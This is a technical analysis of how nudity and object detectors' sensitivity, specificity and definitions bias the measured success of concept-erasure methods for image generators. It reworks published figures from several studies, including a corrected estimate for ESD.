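Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on equal numbers of images with and without each concept. Depending on where the images came from, they report that NudeNet had an accuracy of 74.7% to 78.3% and a recall (sensitivity) of only 49.9% to 56.9%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was about 99%. Together, the recall and precision imply a specificity of 99.3% to 99.8%, and the reported accuracy is exactly the average of the sensitivity and the specificity. An appendix instead defines accuracy as the share of nude images in which NudeNet found at least one exposed part, but that would make it a sensitivity, which doesn't fit the published figures.

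NudeNet therefore missed nearly half of the nude images but raised very few false alarms. The same calculation gives error rates for the other detectors on generated images:

| Detector | Concept | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity | 56.9% | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| CLIP | Nudity | 99.4% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| Q16 | Nudity | 5.8% | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70.2% | 99.9% | 85.1% |
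| ResNet-50 | Church | 75.8% | 100% | 87.9% |

NudeNet and CLIP have almost the same accuracy, but they would give very different estimates of how well an erasure method works. If an edit reduced the true frequency of nudity from 50% to 1%, NudeNet's count would fall from 28.6% to 0.8%, a reduction of 97%. CLIP's count would fall from 71.5% to 44.1%, or only 38%, because CLIP flags 44% of clean images.

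Q16 has a Youden's J of only 0.05 on generated nudes, so the number of images it flags would hardly change if a model stopped producing nudes. Q16 was designed to detect inappropriate content in general and may do better on violence. But Jain and colleagues, who use it for violence, call such measurements inherently noisy and treat their results as indicative.

An object classifier's error rates on photographs may or may not match its error rates on generated images. ResNet-50 recognised 98% of parachutes in ImageNet photographs but 70% of generated ones. For churches, the figures were 74% and 76%.

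The labels for generated images seem to come from the prompts, so some of NudeNet's apparent misses may actually show clothed people. In a second test, Liu and colleagues hand-picked 300 clearly nude images from each source. NudeNet detected at least one exposed body part in 73% of the generated images, and in 58% and 68% of those from the two photograph collections. Its true sensitivity on generated images could be above 57%, but it still misses many obvious cases.

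They also trained a classifier on photographs and generated images. It recognised 99.0% of generated nudes and had a specificity of 99.3%. This classifier is far more accurate than NudeNet, but at a true frequency of 1% its raw count would be 1.6%, further from the truth than NudeNet's 0.8%, because NudeNet's misses happen to offset its false alarms at about that frequency. The new classifier is still the better choice for a corrected count, provided its error rates hold. All these rates come from images made by the unedited model, but an evaluator needs the rates on edited models' outputs.

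### A stricter rule

Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flagged images from their edited model in which they could see no nudity. These included images of blurred patches, covered people, male torsos, armour and puppets. The researchers wrote a stricter rule that counts an image only if female breasts, genitals, the anus or bare buttocks are recognisable.

The rule combines NudeNet's confidence with two scores from LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety. One LlavaGuard score comes from a question about visible anatomy, and the other from a question about whether the picture as a whole is a nude. Each score measures how strongly the model's output favors "yes" over "no". The rule flags an image only if both LlavaGuard scores pass a threshold and either the anatomy score is especially high or NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.70. Requiring this agreement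 reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

On two test sets for the edited model, NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 19.5% and 30.5% of 118 cases. The stricter rule flagged none in either set.

NudeNet and the stricter rule define nudity differently, so these flags are not all mistakes in the ordinary sense. Of 118 images the unedited model generated from ordinary prompts, NudeNet flagged 111 and the stricter rule flagged only 42. Much of that gap may come from partial nudity or bare male chests, which another evaluator might want to count.

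If the stricter rule is right about the edited model, NudeNet's false-positive rate on that model's outputs depends heavily on the test. On ordinary prompts, where the rule also found nothing, NudeNet flagged only 2 of 118 images, or 1.7%. Part of the jump to 30.5% occurs because the larger tests count a case as positive if any of its images is positive, which gives each case several chances of a false alarm. But at 1.7% per image, it would take about 21 images per case to reach 30.5%. Unless the cases were that large, the images must have been harder for NudeNet to classify correctly. An evaluator who measured specificity on ordinary prompts and used it to correct the other two counts would conclude that much of the nudity remained.

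Other detectors raise false alarms too. When Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector still found Swift in eight images across three tests of 50. They looked at all eight and saw no recognisable likeness, but left the uncorrected rates in their table. They published this check only for their own method, so it would be unfair to discount these eight detections while counting every detection in a rival's images. When they erased the tench, a kind of fish, the classifier mislabelled fishing scenes and other fish as tench so often that the researchers did not report a rate.

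### What a count of zero supports

The true frequency can be above zero even when the classifier flags no cases. If the classifier flags a share q of cases on average, the chance that it flags none of 118 is (1 − q)¹¹⁸. That chance falls to 5% when q is 2.5%, so 2.5% is the usual 95% upper limit for the apparent frequency.

The rule also misses some real cases. When Xiang and colleagues checked it on 83 labelled images, it caught 15 of the 19 with explicit anatomy and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. With a sensitivity of 15/19, or 79%, the upper limit on the true frequency is 2.5% / 0.79, or 3.2%. Any false alarms could only have raised the count, so the limit still holds.

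Nineteen images are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers gives a cautious upper limit of 5.7%, or nearly seven cases in 118. The result therefore supports the claim that explicit anatomy appears in less than about 6% of cases, which is a large improvement on the unedited model but a much weaker claim than that it never appears.

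Even this limit may be too low. The researchers chose the rule's thresholds using the same 83 images, so it probably performs somewhat worse on new ones. They also used only images with a clear label, and anatomy that survives an edit may be harder to recognise than in those images. If the rule caught only 30% of surviving anatomy, a zero count would be compatible with a true frequency of about 8%, even if that 30% were known exactly.

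The simplest way to lower the upper limit is to test more images. When none of n images is flagged, the limit is 3 / (n × sensitivity), by a standard approximation. To show that the concept remains in less than 1% of outputs, an evaluator using a rule with 79% sensitivity would need about 380 images with no flags. With NudeNet's 57% sensitivity, the evaluator would need about 530, and a single false alarm would make the count nonzero.

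### The same images under different evaluators

Kil and colleagues scored the same generated images with both NudeNet and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Qwen3-VL sorted the images into four groups: irrelevant, safe, partial nudity and full nudity. Because the images were identical, differences in the settings of the erasure methods can't affect the comparison. The table shows the numbers flagged for 151 prompts in one benchmark:

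| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full nudity according to Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 134 | 112 |
| ESD | 105 | 47 |
| SAFREE | 44 | 32 |
| RECE | 21 | 2 |
| EBSG | 14 | 4 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 9 | 39 |

RECE computes new weights from a formula. SAFREE, SGF and the researchers' own method, EBSG, leave the weights unchanged and steer the model while it generates.

The rankings from NudeNet and Qwen3-VL mostly agree. Of the 12 erasure methods in the full comparison, 11 moved by two places or fewer when the evaluator changed. The exception was SAFREE with SGF, which ranked first under NudeNet and tied for sixth under Qwen3-VL.

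The disagreement is even harder to explain on another benchmark of 1,000 prompts. NudeNet flagged 125 images from SAFREE with SGF and 425 from EBSG, while Qwen3-VL found full nudity in 186 and 154 respectively. If NudeNet's error rates were the same for both methods, the true nudity rate would be at least 30 percentage points lower for SAFREE with SGF. Qwen3-VL should then have found much less nudity from that method, but it found slightly more. Either some error rates depend on the method or the two evaluators measure different things, and both are likely. EBSG often steers images towards clothed figures. If a figure ends up topless or in underwear, Qwen3-VL classifies the image as "partial", but NudeNet may still flag it.

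Qwen3-VL also makes mistakes. Volunteers labelled 328 images covering eight kinds of unsafe content, and the model recognised 32 of the 34 that most of them considered full violations. It also gave that label to 53 of the other 294, a false-positive rate of 18%. The rate must be lower for nudity, because Qwen3-VL found no full nudity in RECE's images for one set of 79 prompts. At 18%, the chance of that would be less than one in a million. Its labels matched the volunteers' on 40 of 43 sexual images when the "safe" and "partial" labels were merged, but 43 images are too few to estimate separate error rates.

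Kil and colleagues also object that detectors count a ruined picture as a success. On the same 79 prompts, 36 of RECE's images contained no person, although the prompts called for one. This is a defect in the edited model but not a classification error, because a picture of noise does lack nudity. The frequency of the concept and the usefulness of the images are separate quantities, and combining them can change a ranking. On 60 prompts about self-harm, Q16 flagged 8 images from a method called SLD-Max and 33 from EBSG. Qwen3-VL counted 3 of SLD-Max's images as both relevant and free of a full violation, compared with 35 of EBSG's. SLD-Max looks better by the first measure and far worse by the second, partly because the second counts irrelevant images as failures.

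### Retention ratios

Some of the disagreement between evaluators disappears if the count after an edit is divided by the count before it. The result is the retention ratio, the share of the concept that seems to remain. If the detector raises no false alarms,

retention ratio = (sensitivity after / sensitivity before) × (true frequency after / true frequency before).

A constant sensitivity therefore cancels.

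Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, report figures that allow a test of this. They scored images with both NudeNet and ImageGuard, a safety classifier based on a multimodal language model. The last two columns are calculated from their rates:

| Method | Flagged by ImageGuard | Flagged by NudeNet | Retained, ImageGuard | Retained, NudeNet |
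|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 51.0% | 29.7% | | |
| SPM | 25.0% | 14.0% | 49% | 47% |
| ESD | 8.0% | 3.0% | 16% | 10% |
| AGE | 8.0% | 4.3% | 16% | 15% |
| RECE | 6.3% | 4.7% | 12% | 16% |
| PAIR | 2.7% | 1.3% | 5% | 4% |

ImageGuard flagged 1.7 times as many images from the unedited model as NudeNet did, and 1.4 to 2.7 times as many from the edited models. The two classifiers' retention ratios are much closer. If ImageGuard raised no false alarms on the unedited model's images, NudeNet found at most 58% of the nudes among them, close to the 57% in Liu and colleagues' test.

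RECE scores better than ESD with ImageGuard and worse with NudeNet, both before and after dividing. The rates are consistent with a test of 300 images per method, in which case each of these differences would be only five images, too few to be good evidence about which of the two is better. PAIR, the researchers' own method, scores better than ESD and RECE with both evaluators. The researchers also used ImageGuard to select PAIR's training images, so the NudeNet result is more independent evidence for PAIR.

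The cancellation fails when false alarms are common relative to correct flags. At a true frequency of 1%, NudeNet with the error rates from Liu's test would correctly flag 0.57% of images and wrongly flag 0.24%. If the frequency had been 50% before the edit, the true retention would be 2% but the measured ratio would be 2.8%. At a true frequency of 0.1%, there would be about four false alarms for every correct flag, so the ratio would mostly reflect false alarms.

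The tests by Xiang and colleagues show a much larger failure. In the test where NudeNet flagged 30.5% of their own model's cases, it flagged 100% for the unedited model and 76.1% for ESD. The stricter rule flagged 39.8% for the unedited model and 5.6% for ESD. ESD seems to retain 76% of the nudity according to NudeNet and 14% according to the stricter rule. Dividing by the unedited model's rate could not remove this disagreement, because it probably comes more from false alarms and different definitions than from missed nudes.

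### Whether erasure changes the detector's error rates

A retention ratio is also inaccurate if the edit makes the remaining examples harder to detect. If sensitivity fell from 57% to 28%, the ratio would be about half what it should be, and the edit would look more effective than it was.

There are good reasons to expect the detector's sensitivity to fall somewhat after an edit. The edit may remove the most obvious examples first and leave those that are small, partly hidden or ambiguous. It may also leave distorted remnants. The edited model of Xiang and colleagues sometimes covers a body with a blur or a texture that resembles censorship, and a slightly weaker version of this effect could leave anatomy that people recognise but a detector misses. UnsafeBench found that recognition drops when unsafe images resemble paintings, so a change in appearance can lower sensitivity.

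The opposing argument is that an edit often either works or fails on a given image. When it fails, the image may look much as it would have without the edit, so the detector should recognise it just as easily. Kim and colleagues' figures give this some support. For the unedited model, NudeNet flagged 0.58 images for every image ImageGuard flagged. Across all six erasure methods they tested, the ratio was 0.53, a difference that chance could easily explain. For ESD alone it was 0.38, which may indicate a fall, but NudeNet flagged only 9 images and ImageGuard only 24. This comparison would also miss a change that affected both detectors equally.

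The strongest evidence for a fall in NudeNet's sensitivity comes from the re-scored images of Kil and colleagues. In the set of 151 prompts, NudeNet left only 17 of the unedited model's images unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 95 of the 112 that Qwen3-VL labeled fully nude, or 85%. For SAFREE with SGF, NudeNet flagged 9 images, so it flagged at most 9 of the 39 that Qwen3-VL labeled fully nude, or 23%. These bounds on sensitivity, measured against Qwen3-VL's labels, hold however the two sets of flags overlap.

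This could mean that Qwen3-VL became less reliable on the steered images, but it would have to be wrong about at least 29 of the 39 to bring NudeNet's sensitivity back to 85%. It could also be that SAFREE with SGF favours images whose nudity NudeNet misses, because it uses NudeNet during generation. But SAFREE with another method, Safe Denoiser, also uses NudeNet and doesn't show this pattern. NudeNet flagged 53 of its images, and Qwen3-VL found full nudity in 37. The case shows that a large fall in sensitivity is possible, but not that ordinary edits cause one. It is also a good reason not to evaluate a method with a detector that the method itself uses.

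Specificity can change too, and it matters more when the concept is rare. Blurred patches and half-formed bodies may trigger a detector even though no anatomy is visible, as happened when NudeNet was run on Xiang and colleagues' images. Remnants can therefore bias the count in either direction. People would have to label both flagged and unflagged images from each edited model to find out which effect is larger.

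### Correcting one published result

Jain and colleagues report that, on the 4,703-prompt benchmark commonly used in nudity tests, NudeNet flagged 17.8% of images from the unedited model and 2.87% after ESD. ESD therefore appears to leave 16% of the nudity.

The test by Liu and colleagues on generated images gives NudeNet a sensitivity of 56.9% and a specificity of 99.76%. If these rates apply at a threshold of 0.45 and to both models, the true frequency after ESD is

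(0.0287 − 0.0024) / (0.569 − 0.0024) = 4.6%.

The same formula gives 31.0% for the unedited model. The correction raises both figures by more than half because NudeNet's misses outnumber its false alarms at these frequencies. The retention ratio falls only slightly, from 16% to 15%.

Other counts in the same table limit how high the false-positive rate could be. NudeNet flagged 0.26%, 0.60% and 0.87% of the images from three edited models. Apart from chance variation, its false-positive rate on each model's images can be no higher than the percentage it flagged. A reasonable range for ESD is therefore 0.24% to 0.87%, unless NudeNet wrongly flags ESD's images more often than those models' images. For sensitivity, a reasonable range is 50%, the lowest figure in Liu's main test, to 73%, the figure for hand-picked generated nudes.

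The last two rows of the table are calculated as if ESD changed NudeNet's error rates. One row halves the sensitivity, and the other raises the false-positive rate to 1.7%, the share of images from ordinary prompts that NudeNet flagged when the stricter rule found nothing.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Unedited model | After ESD | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 17.8% | 2.9% | 16% |
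| 57% | 0.24% | 31.0% | 4.6% | 15% |
| 73% | 0.87% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 35.4% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 57% before, 28% after | 0.24% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 30% |
| 57% | 0.24% before, 1.7% after | 31.0% | 2.1% | 7% |

If the edit left the detector's error rates unchanged, between 2.8% and 5.3% of the images after ESD contain nudity. If it changed them as in the last two rows, the range is 2.1% to 9.3%. Sampling error adds about 0.8 points either way to the 4.6% estimate, much less than the uncertainty about the detector. Under all these assumptions, ESD removed at least about 70% of the nudity, but about 100 to 440 of the 4,703 images could still contain it.
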